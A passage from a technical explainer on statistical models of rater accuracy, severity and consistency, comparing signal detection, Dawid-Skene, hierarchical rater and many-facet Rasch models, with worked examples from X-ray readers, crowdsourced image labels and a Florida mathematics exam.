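$$\ln\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid\text{answers})}{P(\text{negative}\mid\text{answers})} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \sum_{\text{said yes}} \ln\frac{h_j}{f_j} - \sum_{\text{said no}} \ln\frac{1-f_j}{1-h_j}$$

The first term is the total before any rater has answered, which is −2.85 for the X-rays. Each yes raises the total and each no lowers it.

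| | A yes adds | A no subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 4.25 | 1.44 |
| Reader 2 | 2.90 | 1.00 |
| Reader 3 | 4.32 | 1.37 |

For the 11 films above, the sum is −2.85 + 2.90 + 4.32 − 1.44 = 2.93, which corresponds to odds of about 19 to 1, or a probability of 95%.

If a rater changes a no to a yes, the log-odds rise by the two amounts together:

$$\ln\frac{h_j}{f_j} + \ln\frac{1-f_j}{1-h_j} = \operatorname{logit}(h_j) - \operatorname{logit}(f_j) = d_j$$

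So if we use the logistic curve, the weight of a rater's vote is the rater's detection parameter, d. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, derived the same weight another way, as the logit of the hit rate plus the logit of the share of negatives the rater labels correctly. A spammer, whose d is 0, gets no weight. A rater with a negative d gets a negative weight, so a yes from that rater counts as evidence for no.

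A rater's criterion determines how the weight is split between yes and no. A strict rater seldom says yes by mistake but misses many positives, so a yes from that rater counts for a lot and a no counts for little. When the invented Raters A and B disagree about an item from a balanced set, a majority vote is tied, but the model labels the item positive either way. The probability that it is positive is 72% if B said yes. If A said yes, it is still 67%, because B's no is weak evidence.

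### The same model as Dawid and Skene's

Dawid and Skene gave each rater a *confusion matrix*, a table with a row for each true category and a column for each answer. Each cell holds the probability that the rater gives that answer when that category is the true one. They did not mention impressions or criteria. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists judged patients' fitness for surgery.

For yes-or-no labels, a confusion matrix has two rows and two columns, and each row adds up to 1, so each rater has two free numbers, the hit rate and the false alarm rate. These carry the same information as detection (d) and the criterion (c). Dawid and Skene's model and the signal detection model therefore have the same likelihood and give the same probability that any particular item's true label is yes. Using the normal curve instead of the logistic one would change d and c but not the rates or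 the labels. An analyst who has already run Dawid and Skene's method can compute d and c from its output with two lines of arithmetic.

The two models differ when there are more than two categories. The anaesthetists used a four-point scale, and as Walter and Irwig point out, each of their confusion matrices has 12 free numbers, or 60 for all five. The signal detection model would need only 4 per rater, or 20 in all, because it assumes the categories are ordered and evenly spaced. Dawid and Skene's method doesn't require ordered categories, so it also suits labels such as animal species, to which the signal detection model does not apply.

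### What later models add

Later work keeps the confusion matrix or the signal detection model at its core and relaxes one assumption or another.

**Features of the items.** Raykar and colleagues wanted to train software to recognise cancer in medical images from several radiologists' labels. They used Dawid and Skene's model of the raters for two categories and added a classifier, which uses measurements of each image to give it its own starting probability of cancer. The classifier's score replaces ln[p/(1 − p)] in the equation for the log-odds, and EM updates the classifier along with the rates.

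The area under the curve measured how well the estimated labels matched biopsies. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Raters | Majority vote | Raykar and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Five simulated radiologists, two of them experts | 0.962 | 0.991 |
| Eight simulated radiologists, one of them an expert | 0.872 | 0.967 |
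| Four real radiologists, 75 breast lesions | 0.937 | 0.944 |

In the first row, the best radiologist was right on 90% of positives and 95% of negatives, and the worst on 55% and 58%. By the formula above, the best one's vote weighs about 5.1 and the worst one's 0.5. The best radiologist can outvote all three novices together, which is impossible under a majority vote. But the simulated radiologists made their errors independently, as the model assumes. With real radiologists, the gain was only 0.007, on a small set of lesions. The gain was larger for the classifier trained on those lesions, which scored 0.879 with the model, compared with 0.828 with majority labels and 0.909 with the biopsy results.

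Welinder and colleagues explicitly base their model on signal detection theory. Each image has a position on a line, and each worker sees that position blurred by noise. A worker's *competence* is higher when there is less noise, and their *bias* is where they put the boundary between yes and no. A hard image lies close to every worker's boundary, so in this model workers' errors are not independent given the image's true class.

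They also let images differ along several dimensions at once, and represent a worker's *expertise* as a direction, which sets how much weight the worker gives each dimension. This is useful when people disagree about what they are looking for. In one test, 40 workers per image said whether they could see a duck in each of 240 photographs, which showed ducks, geese, grebes (diving birds that look like ducks), or no prominent bird. The fitted model showed roughly three groups of workers. One group picked out only the ducks, another also labelled grebes as ducks, and a third included geese too.

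The majority vote was right on 68.3% of the photographs and the new model on 75.4%, a difference of about 17 photographs. Since 140 of the 240 photographs contained no duck, answering "no duck" every time would have been right on 58%. Even with forty votes per photograph, the majority was often wrong because so many workers made the same mistake.

The comparison included GLAD, a 2009 model that gives each worker an ability and each image a difficulty but has no criterion for where a worker draws the line between yes and no. It scored 60.4%, worse than the majority vote. In simulations, GLAD also did worse than the majority vote when workers' criteria differed widely.

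**Items that are hard for everyone.** Dawid and Skene's model assumes that a rater is equally likely to get any two positive items right. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* subtracts a difficulty β for each item from the log-odds that the rater labels it correctly:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{rater } j \text{ is right on item } i) = \alpha_j - \beta_i$$

Each rater has one α for positive items and another for negative ones. In fuller versions, items also differ in how sharply they separate good raters from poor ones and in how easy they are to guess.

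The paper compares how well each model predicts ratings left out of the fit, rather than scoring its labels against a known truth. It uses a log score, on which higher is better. Majority vote can be included in the comparison because it amounts to a model in which all raters are equally accurate and all items equally hard.

| Model | Dental X-rays, five dentists | Sentence pairs, online workers |
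|---|---|---|
| Behind the majority vote: identical raters, identical items | −9,605 | −5,489 |
| Dawid and Skene: raters differ | −8,750 | −5,084 |
| Raters differ and items differ in difficulty | −8,699 | −5,097 |
| Full model | −8,679 | −5,123 |

Most of the improvement comes from letting raters differ. Including item difficulty in the model helps a little for the dentists and not at all for the online workers, many of whom rated few items.

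Difficulty does matter for the spread of votes, though. This shows up when new ratings are simulated from each fitted model and the yeses for each item are counted. In both datasets, Dawid and Skene's model produced too many items with a middling number of yeses. The real dentists agreed more often than it predicted, presumably because some X-rays are obvious. Adding difficulty fixed this for the dentists, but no model matched the online workers' counts well. The log scores are not a perfect guide, because a few of the models with the best scores on the dental data failed this check on vote counts. Those models give each dentist a single accuracy for positives and negatives.

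### Majority vote against the models in 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether these models are worth the trouble. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) describes a procedure that labels texts by a simple majority vote of eleven language models. According to the paper, earlier studies found that with 10 to 20 fairly good annotators, a majority vote beats Dawid and Skene's model and GLAD, because the more complex models overfit noise. The paper also lists ease of explanation as an advantage of majority voting.

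*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of the recent tests, on six datasets with known true labels. It compares the majority vote, Dawid and Skene's model, GLAD and MACE (a model that looks for spammers) with *item response models*, which come from educational testing and treat raters like pupils sitting an exam whose correct answers are unknown. The item response models came first on four of the six datasets, but only by small margins. There was often little room to improve on the majority vote, which was right about 89% of the time on the two yes-or-no datasets, covering sentence pairs and film reviews, and 99% of the time on a set of photographs with about 51 labels each.

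Dawid and Skene's model did well on a set of photographs of lookalike animals, where workers regularly mistook particular species for each other. When the researchers replaced some workers' labels with random ones, the model still outperformed the item response models if few workers were affected, but did worse than them if many were. Every method's advantage over the majority vote grew with the number of affected workers.

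They also trained classifiers on the labels. Compared with training on majority labels, no method that used the individual ratings significantly improved both accuracy (measured by the F1 score) and calibration (how well a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right).

Simulated votes give larger gains. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three, five or seven independent votes per item, some of them from hostile annotators. Dawid and Skene's method recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than the majority vote. Without hostile annotators, the gain fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. When annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, the gain rose to between 8.7 and 10.8 points. In that last case, the whole group was strict, like Rater B. A method that estimates each rater's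 hit rate and false alarm rate separately can correct for a shared criterion, at least when errors are as independent as they were in this simulation. A weighted vote with only one reliability score per annotator barely improved on the majority vote.

Assuming two classes can also reduce accuracy. *AGORA* (2026), which combines scores from language models acting as judges, considers items whose quality varies continuously and which are divided into classes only for convenience. Dawid and Skene's model is then wrong, and adding more items does not correct the error. The paper proves that, as the number of items grows, the model is guaranteed to overtake a plain average only if averaging loses at least as much accuracy as forcing the items into classes does.

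## Estimating bias and variability on ordered scores

A rater who scores answers from 0 to 4 can miss by one point or by three, in either direction, so a full confusion matrix for that rater has 20 free parameters. The hierarchical rater model describes the whole matrix with two parameters, the bias φ and the variability ψ. It also uses the fact that one student wrote several of the answers, which Dawid and Skene's model ignores.

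Patz and colleagues applied the model to a field test of Florida's grade 5 mathematics exam. In it, 557 students answered 11 open questions, nine scored from 0 to 2 and two from 0 to 4. In total, 38 raters scored the answers, with six ratings for each.

### From ability to ideal rating to score

The model has three stages. Each student has an ability, θ, and abilities follow a bell curve. Ability affects how good an answer is likely to be, and the ideal rating, ξ, represents the answer's quality. Each rater then turns the ideal rating into a score.

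A standard model from educational testing, the partial credit model, links ability to the ideal rating:

$$\ln\frac{P(\xi = k)}{P(\xi = k-1)} = \theta - \beta - \gamma_k$$

Here β is the difficulty of the question, and γ_k is the extra difficulty of deserving a k instead of a k − 1. For question 9, scored from 0 to 4, the Florida estimates are β = −0.28 and γ_1 to γ_4 = 0.24, −0.54, 0.64 and −0.34. The average student has an ability of −1.01, so the log-odds of deserving a 1 instead of a 0 are −1.01 + 0.28 − 0.24 = −0.97. Repeating this calculation for the other steps gives the student a 55% chance of writing an answer that deserves a 0, 21% for a 1, 17% for a 2, 4% for a 3 and 3% for a 4.

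For a rater with bias φ and variability ψ, the probability of giving the score k is

$$P(\text{score } k \mid \xi) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(k-\xi-\phi)^2}{2\psi^2}\right)$$

This is a bell curve centred on ξ + φ with spread ψ, evaluated only at the whole-number scores. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so to get the probabilities we calculate the right-hand side for each possible score and divide each result by their total.

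Florida's Rater 16 had estimates of φ = −0.25 and ψ = 0.72 on questions 9 to 11. If an answer deserves a 2, this rater's curve is centred on 1.75. For the scores 0 to 4, the right-hand side is 0.05, 0.58, 0.94, 0.22 and 0.01, which adds up to 1.80. The chance that the rater gives a 2 is therefore 0.94/1.80, or 52%. The table compares this rater with Rater 13 (φ = −0.07, ψ = 0.43) and Rater 38 (φ = −0.02, ψ = 0.06).

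| Score given to an answer that deserves a 2 | Rater 16 | Rater 13 | Rater 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 1 | 32% | 9% | under 1% |
| 2 | 52% | 87% | over 99% |
| 3 | 12% | 4% | under 1% |
| 4 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

The invented neutral rater with d = 1.68 gave an essay the score it deserved about 60% of the time, which corresponds to a ψ of about 0.65. A neutral rater with a ψ of 0.45 would do so about 86% of the time, which corresponds to a d of about 2.9.

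### Reading bias and variability together

The bias φ is close to the average shift in a rater's scores when ψ is about 0.5 or more and the answer belongs in the middle of the scale. Rater 16 has a φ of −0.25, and this rater's scores for an answer that deserves a 2 average 1.75. For a more consistent rater, φ can be misleading. Rater 37's φ of −0.36 is further from zero than Rater 16's, but with a ψ of only 0.24, this rater would mark a 2 down to a 1 only about 8% of the time, an average shift of −0.08 points.

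When a rater's variability ψ is very small, the bias φ cannot be estimated precisely. If ψ is 0.05, a rater with a φ of −0.4 and one with a φ of +0.4 both give the ideal rating every time, because the nearest whole number to the centre of the curve is the same. One can then conclude from the data only that φ lies between −0.5 and +0.5. For Rater 38, the 95% interval runs from −0.46 to 0.44. Patz and colleagues attribute this to using a continuous number to describe shifts that can only happen in whole points. The wide interval does little harm as long as nobody takes it as a sign that the rater is unreliable.

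A rater can only err upward on an answer that deserves the lowest score and downward on one that deserves the highest. Rater 16 is severe, but still gives an average of 0.2 to answers that deserve a 0, and 3.6 to answers that deserve a 4.

John Michael Linacre, who introduced the many-facet Rasch model discussed below, criticises how the hierarchical model handles these ends in *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*. Suppose a very lenient rater has φ = 1 and ψ = 0.72. For an answer that deserves a 4, the curve peaks at 5, which isn't on the scale. The model drops the impossible scores and rescales the probabilities of the others, which gives a 4 about 95% of the time and a 3 about 5%. Linacre would add the probability of a 5 or higher to that of a 4, bringing it to about 99%. Linacre thinks leaving out the off-scale probability makes lenient raters look even more lenient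 than they are and severe raters more severe.

### How the model infers an ideal rating

The hierarchical model estimates ideal ratings much as the latent class model estimated which X-rays were positive. Suppose Rater 16 gives the average student's answer to question 9 a 1. Bayes' theorem then gives the ideal rating a 38% chance of being 0, a 41% chance of being 1 and a 20% chance of being 2. If Rater 13 then gives the same answer a 2, the chance that the ideal rating is 2 rises to 91%. Rater 13's score counts for more because this rater is less variable.

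The student's other answers also affect the estimated ideal rating. If the student's ability is 0, about 1.2 standard deviations above average, and the only rating is a 1 from Rater 16, the ideal rating is more likely to be 2 (49%) than 1 (36%). Using the other answers helps when measuring the student, but it is less suitable for scoring a single answer fairly, because two identical answers with identical ratings can get different ideal ratings.

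Patz and colleagues fitted the model by *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which draws thousands of plausible values for each unknown instead of searching for a single best set. Each round draws the ideal ratings given the current rater parameters, then the rater parameters given those ideal ratings. It also draws the questions' difficulties and the students' abilities. They discarded the first 1,000 rounds, kept the next 10,000, and reported the median of the draws as the estimate and the middle 95% as its interval. They started with very weak assumptions about each rater, but suggest that scores on answers with known ratings, which raters often have to mark before they qualify, could supply better starting information.

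The fit took about half an hour on a 2002 workstation. *Item Response Models for Multiple Ratings* (Robitzsch and Steinfeld, 2024) documents immer, a free R package that can fit the hierarchical rater model and simulate data from it.

### The Florida raters

The study compared three ways of dividing up the scoring, and two raters scored each answer under each arrangement. Seven raters scored whole booklets of 11 questions. Others scored one question at a time or blocks of three or four, and 15 of them did both.

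With all the ratings included, 37 of the 38 raters had a bias between −0.34 and +0.05, and Rater 19 had a bias of −0.64. When bias is below −0.5, the most likely score is one point below the ideal rating, so an answer that deserves a 2 would more often than not get a lower score from this rater. But Rater 19 scored only 70 answers, and the 95% interval runs from −0.88 to −0.46, so the true bias could be slightly above −0.5.

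Variability was between 0.35 and 0.56 for 34 of the raters. In the middle of a five-point scale, an unbiased rater would match the ideal rating about 97% of the time with a variability of 0.35 and about 71% of the time with 0.56. The highest variability was 0.70.

Thirty-five of the 38 estimated biases are negative, which is odd if the ideal rating is a consensus of the same raters. Linacre's point about the ends of the scale may explain part of this pattern. The questions were hard, and on question 11 both raters in the one-question arrangement gave a 0 to 514 of the 557 answers. Raters seldom misjudge an empty or hopeless answer. With ψ = 0.43, moving φ from 0 to −0.2 cuts the predicted chance that an answer deserving a 0 gets a 1 from about 6% to 2%. A slightly negative φ may therefore reflect how easy it is to recognize answers that deserve a 0 as much as it reflects severity.

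Patz and colleagues also estimated an average bias and variability for each arrangement.

| What raters scored | Bias | Variability |
|---|---|---|
| Whole booklets | −0.076 | 0.456 |
| One question at a time | −0.189 | 0.401 |
| Blocks of three or four questions | −0.148 | 0.398 |

Raters who scored one question at a time were a little more severe, by about 0.11 on the φ scale, and a little more consistent than those who scored whole booklets. The intervals for these two groups don't overlap, but none of the seven booklet raters worked under another arrangement, so the difference may come from the raters and not the arrangement. The comparison between single questions and blocks is fairer because many of the same people did both. In that comparison, the intervals overlap slightly for bias and almost completely for variability.

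Giving each rater a single question can also break the linkage between raters, so that a rater's harshness looks like difficulty in the question. *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* therefore recommends rotating raters among questions. Florida used several raters per question, which lets the model compare them with each other, but if everyone who scored a question was equally harsh, the model would still overestimate the question's difficulty.

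Raters in other groups differ much more than the Florida raters, who were trained professionals. Molenaar, Uluman and colleagues (2021), in *The Hierarchical Rater Thresholds Model for Multiple Raters and Multiple Items*, analysed ten mathematics questions answered by 150 Turkish students and scored from 0 to 5 by four school teachers. Using the hierarchical rater model, they estimated the teachers' biases at −0.59, 0.36, 0.69 and 0.46 and their variabilities at between 0.64 and 1.04. The harshest and most lenient teachers were about 1.3 points apart.

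Estimating a single bias per teacher also hid differences between questions. When Molenaar and colleagues let bias vary by question, the first teacher's bias ranged from −1.16 on one question to +0.47 on another. They also found that ψ is a poor indicator of which teachers spread their scores most widely. ψ measures scatter around the ideal rating, so a teacher who avoids the ends of the scale can have a narrow range of scores and still have a high ψ from misjudging many answers.

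### When more ratings change the verdict on a rater

Patz and colleagues first fitted the model to two ratings per answer on questions 9 to 11, and later to all six ratings on all 11 questions. The variability estimates changed a lot for some raters.

| Rater | ψ from two ratings, questions 9–11 | ψ from six ratings, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 36 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
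| 38 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Rater 36 at first looked almost perfectly consistent. On question 10, however, Rater 36 and colleagues disagreed about 36 of the 501 answers they shared, and in 22 of those cases Rater 36 gave a 2 and the colleague a 1. With only two ratings per answer, there was little evidence of who was right. The fit mostly favoured Rater 36's scores and estimated that the colleagues, Raters 12 and 15, were severe. After four more ratings of each answer were added, Rater 36's variability, ψ, rose to 0.37. Patz and colleagues interpret the change as disagreement with the raters in the other arrangements, with no strong trend towards higher or lower scores. A ψ of 0.37 is still good and implies a match with the ideal rating about 95% of the time.

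Rater 16 went the other way. In the smaller dataset, Patz and colleagues were practically certain that this rater's variability exceeded 0.6 and that no other rater's did, and suggested looking for causes such as fatigue or a misunderstanding of the scoring guide. Most of the evidence came from question 9, where Raters 13 and 16 both scored 490 answers:

| Rater 13 gave | Rater 16 gave 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
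|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 235 | 37 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 22 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 54 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 51 |

The two raters disagreed about 114 answers, or 23%. Only 67 other answers to question 9 linked either of them to a third rater, so the model had little data for separating their variabilities, and it attributed most of the disagreement to Rater 16. With all the data, Rater 16's variability is 0.56 and the other rater's is 0.52. Part of this change may be real, since both also scored other questions in the block arrangement. Still, a manager who had acted on the first fit would have singled out Rater 16, who turned out to be only slightly noisier than the other rater.

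The table also shows a pattern that one bias parameter can't express. Where Rater 13 gave a 0, Rater 16 gave a higher score 46 times. Where Rater 13 gave a 2, 3 or 4, Rater 16 gave a lower score 49 times and a higher score 6 times. Some of this is unavoidable because no score can fall below 0 or rise above 4. Models with a separate criterion for each score could test whether Rater 16 also favours the middle scores.

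The estimate of Rater 38's variability stayed low after the extra ratings were added, but the evidence for it is weak. Rater 38 scored 250 answers, all to question 11, and both raters in the one-question arrangement gave 230 of them a 0. The data don't show how Rater 38 would have done on question 9.

### Six ratings against two

Extra ratings helped much less with estimating the students' abilities. Patz and colleagues compared the 95% intervals for five students under three amounts of data.

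| Data used | Average width of the five intervals |
|---|---|
| 3 questions, 2 ratings per answer | 2.47 |
| 11 questions, 2 ratings per answer | 1.71 |
| 11 questions, 6 ratings per answer | 1.69 |

Going from 3 questions to 11 narrowed the intervals by about 31%, while tripling the number of ratings narrowed them by about 1%. For one of the five students, the interval grew from 1.26 to 1.50, probably because raters in different arrangements disagreed about that student's work. Five students are a small sample, but the result is what we would expect. With six ratings, we can estimate fairly precisely what an answer was worth, but we need more questions to tell whether the student was lucky or careless on that one. In simulations, Song and colleagues also found that ability estimates became more accurate as tests got longer.

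### The many-facet Rasch model

The main alternative comes from a family of models named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. In the basic Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Many-facet models, as Eckes (2009), in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, explains, add further variables, such as raters, tasks or scoring criteria. With raters added, the model is

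$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta - \beta - \gamma_k - \eta$$

where η is the rater's severity. This is the partial credit equation with one more term, but it now describes the score the rater gives instead of the ideal rating. A rater with η = 0.23 has odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores that are about 21% lower than those of a rater with η = 0. Wang (2025), in *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment*, divides models of raters into two broad families, the many-facet models and the hierarchical ones.

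The basic many-facet model has no counterpart to ψ, so it assumes that all raters are equally consistent. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), extended versions that let severity shift or account for response styles also make this assumption.

A more serious problem is that the model has no ideal rating. It multiplies the probabilities of all the scores as if each were fresh evidence about the student, even when six of them are ratings of the same answer. Patz and colleagues explain the consequence with a simpler model in which all errors follow bell curves. Suppose a student's answers vary around their ability with variance A, and raters' scores vary around an answer's quality with variance B. With J questions and R raters per answer, the variance of the student's average score is

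$$\frac{A}{J} + \frac{B}{JR}$$

Adding raters shrinks only the second term. If we ignore the fact that the raters scored the same answers, we get (A + B)/(JR), which shrinks towards zero as R grows. Here is what that does with A = 1 and B = 0.25:

| Questions | Raters per answer | Correct standard error | Standard error if every rating counts as fresh evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
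| 5 | 6 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

With a hundred raters and five questions, the naive calculation makes the student's ability look almost exactly known. The hierarchical model never estimates ability more precisely than the same questions would allow if we knew every ideal rating. Patz and colleagues cite Mariano's proof of both results. They also cite simulations by Donoghue and Hombo in which the many-facet model's standard errors were too small even with two raters per answer.

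The same problem arises in AI evaluation. Twenty people who each rate a chatbot's answers to the same 50 prompts produce 1,000 ratings, but those ratings give only limited evidence of how it would answer other prompts.

### The two models on simulated and real data

To compare the models, Patz and colleagues simulated 500 students answering five questions, each scored from 0 to 4 by the same three raters. They set the raters' biases to −0.07, −0.25 and −0.02 and their variabilities to 0.43, 0.72 and 0.06. The hierarchical model's estimates were close to these values, although the interval for the most consistent rater's bias ran from −0.40 to 0.41.

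The many-facet model pulled the estimates towards the middle. It estimated the variance of student ability at 3.32, when the true value was 4, and made the easiest and hardest questions look less extreme than they were. Patz and colleagues attribute this partly to the noisy raters. An unreliable rater gives middling scores to some very good and very bad answers, and a model that assumes all raters are equally reliable gives those scores the same weight as a reliable rater's.

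The table shows five of the simulated students, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Student | True ability | Many-facet Rasch model | Hierarchical rater model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −5.64 | −2.99 (−4.11 to −1.97) | −3.96 (−6.46 to −2.28) |
| Lower quartile | −1.53 | −1.78 (−2.67 to −0.91) | −2.05 (−3.57 to −0.80) |
| Median | −0.13 | −0.69 (−1.36 to −0.10) | −0.83 (−2.03 to 0.15) |
| Upper quartile | 1.21 | 1.39 (0.81 to 2.06) | 1.32 (0.35 to 2.39) |
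| Highest | 6.03 | 2.72 (1.98 to 3.78) | 3.46 (1.89 to 6.12) |

The many-facet intervals are about half as wide as the hierarchical model's, and they miss the true values for the lowest and highest students. The hierarchical model's intervals include all five true values. The comparison favours the hierarchical model because Patz and colleagues used it to generate the data.

The Florida data are a fairer test. Patz and colleagues compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each parameter. Lower is better, and a difference of 10 counts as strong evidence. The many-facet model scored 55,667 and the hierarchical model 35,198, even though it has 38 more parameters. Letting bias and variability depend on how raters divided the work did not improve the BIC (35,200). Much of the gap between the two models arises because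 the many-facet model wrongly treats the six ratings of each answer as independent. The gap is therefore good evidence that ratings of the same answer should be modeled as dependent, but not that a bell curve describes each rater's errors correctly.

Molenaar and colleagues found the same weakness in the Turkish data. They fitted their hierarchical model, which treats the quality of each answer as continuous, and a version without that shared quality, which works like a many-facet model. On a measure of misfit where values up to 0.08 are acceptable, the hierarchical versions scored between 0.058 and 0.079, and the many-facet versions scored about 0.18.

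### Independent experts or scoring machines

Linacre's defence of the many-facet model begins with the role of the raters. If they are independent experts, each with a legitimate view of the performance, every rater adds information, much as another test question would. If they are meant to act as scoring machines that all give the same mark, extra ratings add no information about the person being rated, and the right response is quality control. Linacre concedes that real raters are somewhere in between, because their employers tell them both to use their expertise and to agree with each other.

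Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* similarly distinguishes raters in medicine, who tend to behave like independent experts, from essay graders, who are supposed to work like machines. It counted about 500 serious uses of the Facets software in 2009, most of them in medicine.

The argument is a good reason not to assume that experts should agree on one "true" score, but it doesn't justify the many-facet model's precision when the goal is to measure a person. Ten expert examiners who watch a trainee doctor treat one patient may each notice something different, but they all see the same patient on the same day, so if the trainee had a bad morning, all ten ratings will reflect it. The many-facet model is safer when each rater sees a different performance, or when the analyst only wants to compare the severity of raters and doesn't rely on the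 standard errors.

### Opposite signs for severity

A severe rater has a positive severity value in the many-facet model, because the equation subtracts severity, but a negative φ in the hierarchical model. In the simulation, the estimates for Rater 2, who is severe, were +0.23 in the many-facet model and −0.26 in the hierarchical model. Their similar sizes are a coincidence, since the first is a shift in log-odds and the second is in score points.

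The sign of a rater's bias is easy to misread. Molenaar and colleagues define a large positive φ as lenient, but then rank the teacher with the lowest φ as the least severe. Before using either model's output, an analyst should find a rater whose average score is clearly below that of colleagues who scored the same answers, and check whether the software gives that rater a positive or negative bias.

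## Choosing a rater model when bias differs along the scale or over time

In the hierarchical rater model, the bias φ shifts all of a rater's scores in the same direction. A single shift can't describe raters who avoid the ends of the scale, never use certain scores, mix up two neighbouring grades, mark one group of people more harshly than another, or change how they score over the weeks.

Rater 16 from the Florida mathematics test may be a mild example of a rater whose bias differs along the scale. Raters 13 and 16 both scored the same 490 answers to question 9, and their averages were nearly equal (1.10 and 1.08), based on counts published by Patz and colleagues. But Rater 16 gave fewer 0s (249 against 281) and fewer 4s (52 against 61), and more than twice as many 1s (82 against 35).

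### A separate cut for every score

DeCarlo, Kim and Johnson (2011), in *A Hierarchical Rater Model for Constructed Responses*, kept the upper part of the hierarchical model, in which a student's ability affects how good each answer is likely to be. For the raters, they replaced φ and ψ with the signal detection model used earlier for the X-ray readers, with one criterion for every boundary between scores:

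$$P(\text{score} \le k \mid \xi) = G(c_k - d\,\xi)$$

Here ξ is the ideal rating, which DeCarlo and colleagues write as η, and G is a logistic or normal curve. The combined model, HRM-SDT, has four parameters per rater on a four-point scale, two more than the original model.

Dividing a criterion by d gives its position in score points, which makes raters easy to compare. The table shows four invented raters, all with normal noise and d = 1.68. Each scores 100 essays, 25 for each true grade from 1 to 4.

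| Rater | Cut between 1 and 2 | Cut between 2 and 3 | Cut between 3 and 4 | Number of 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 25, 25, 25, 25 |
| Severe | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 37, 25, 24, 14 |
| Central | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 14, 36, 36, 14 |
| Never gives a 1 | none | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0, 50, 25, 25 |

Severity moves all the cuts up together, while centrality moves the outer cuts apart. If a rater never gives a 1, their lowest cut is so low that no essay falls below it. Patterson (2013), in *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items*, says the original hierarchical model cannot adequately describe centrality or this partial use of the scale.

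In *Studies of Rater and Item Effects in Rater Models*, Zhao (2020) ran simulations that varied rater severity, centrality and question difficulty, sometimes together, and found that HRM-SDT separated them in most conditions. Patterson simulated students who answered one compulsory question and chose between two others, one much harder than the other. The model's estimates were good when students chose at random, but the rater and question parameters had serious errors when the choice depended on ability.

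### Why 1/d and ψ are not interchangeable

The two kinds of rater model are closely related. Suppose the noise is normal and the criteria are evenly spaced, with

$$c_k = d\,(k + \tfrac{1}{2} - \varphi)$$

The rater's impression is dξ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Dividing the impression and the cuts by d gives an impression of ξ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1/d, and cuts at k + ½ − φ. So the rater in effect adds the bias φ and this noise to the ideal rating, then rounds to the nearest score. Results beyond either end of the scale become the lowest or highest score, which is how Linacre wanted the hierarchical model to treat them.

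So φ keeps its meaning as a shift in score points, and it is tempting to read 1/d as ψ. But the same number gives different raters. Take an unbiased rater in the middle of a long scale, with either value at 0.43:

- If 1/d = 0.43, the score is exact when the noise stays within half a point either way, which happens about 75% of the time.
- If ψ = 0.43, the formula compares the height of the bell curve at the ideal rating with its height a full point away, which is only 6.7% as great. The score is exact about 88% of the time.

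To match the second rater, 1/d would have to be about 0.32, so d would be 3.1. In the middle of the scale, ψ² ≈ 1/d² + 1/12 is a good approximation when 1/d is about 0.3 or more. ψ describes the scatter of the final scores and 1/d the scatter of the impressions behind them, so ψ² includes the 1/12 of variance that rounding adds.

Bias estimates don't carry over exactly from one model to the other either. Florida's Rater 37, with φ = −0.36 and ψ = 0.24, would mark a 2 down to a 1 about 8% of the time. A rater who rounds, with the same φ and 1/d = 0.24, would do so about 28% of the time. Most published values of d also come from models that use the logistic curve, for which the noise is about 1.8/d score points rather than 1/d.

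### Recognising centrality

A rater who gives few scores at either end of the scale may have received mostly middling essays, so this pattern is weak evidence of centrality. Comparing how widely two raters' scores spread on the same essays gives better evidence. Sorting the essays by one rater's scores instead would make any noisy colleague look central, because some of the essays with a top score got it by luck. On question 9, the standard deviation was 1.45 for Rater 13 and 1.35 for Rater 16, which fits mild centrality in Rater 16.

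Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, tested four warning signs. They simulated 25 raters with known degrees of centrality, who scored 1,000 people on four criteria, with two raters per person. Then they checked how closely each sign followed the true centrality. Three of the signs come from the many-facet Rasch model:

- *Infit* measures how far a rater's scores stray from the model's expected scores. Its normal value is 1, and testing programmes often read a low value as centrality.
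- The *residual–expected correlation* is negative if the rater scores good work lower than expected and poor work higher.
- The *threshold spread* measures how far apart the rater's boundaries between scores lie.

The fourth sign is the standard deviation of the rater's raw scores. The table shows each sign's average correlation with true centrality. Half the criteria were easy and half hard, with difficulties 1, 1.5 or 2 units either side of zero in the three columns.

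| Warning sign | ±1 | ±1.5 | ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infit | −0.71 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Residual–expected correlation | −0.98 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| Threshold spread | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
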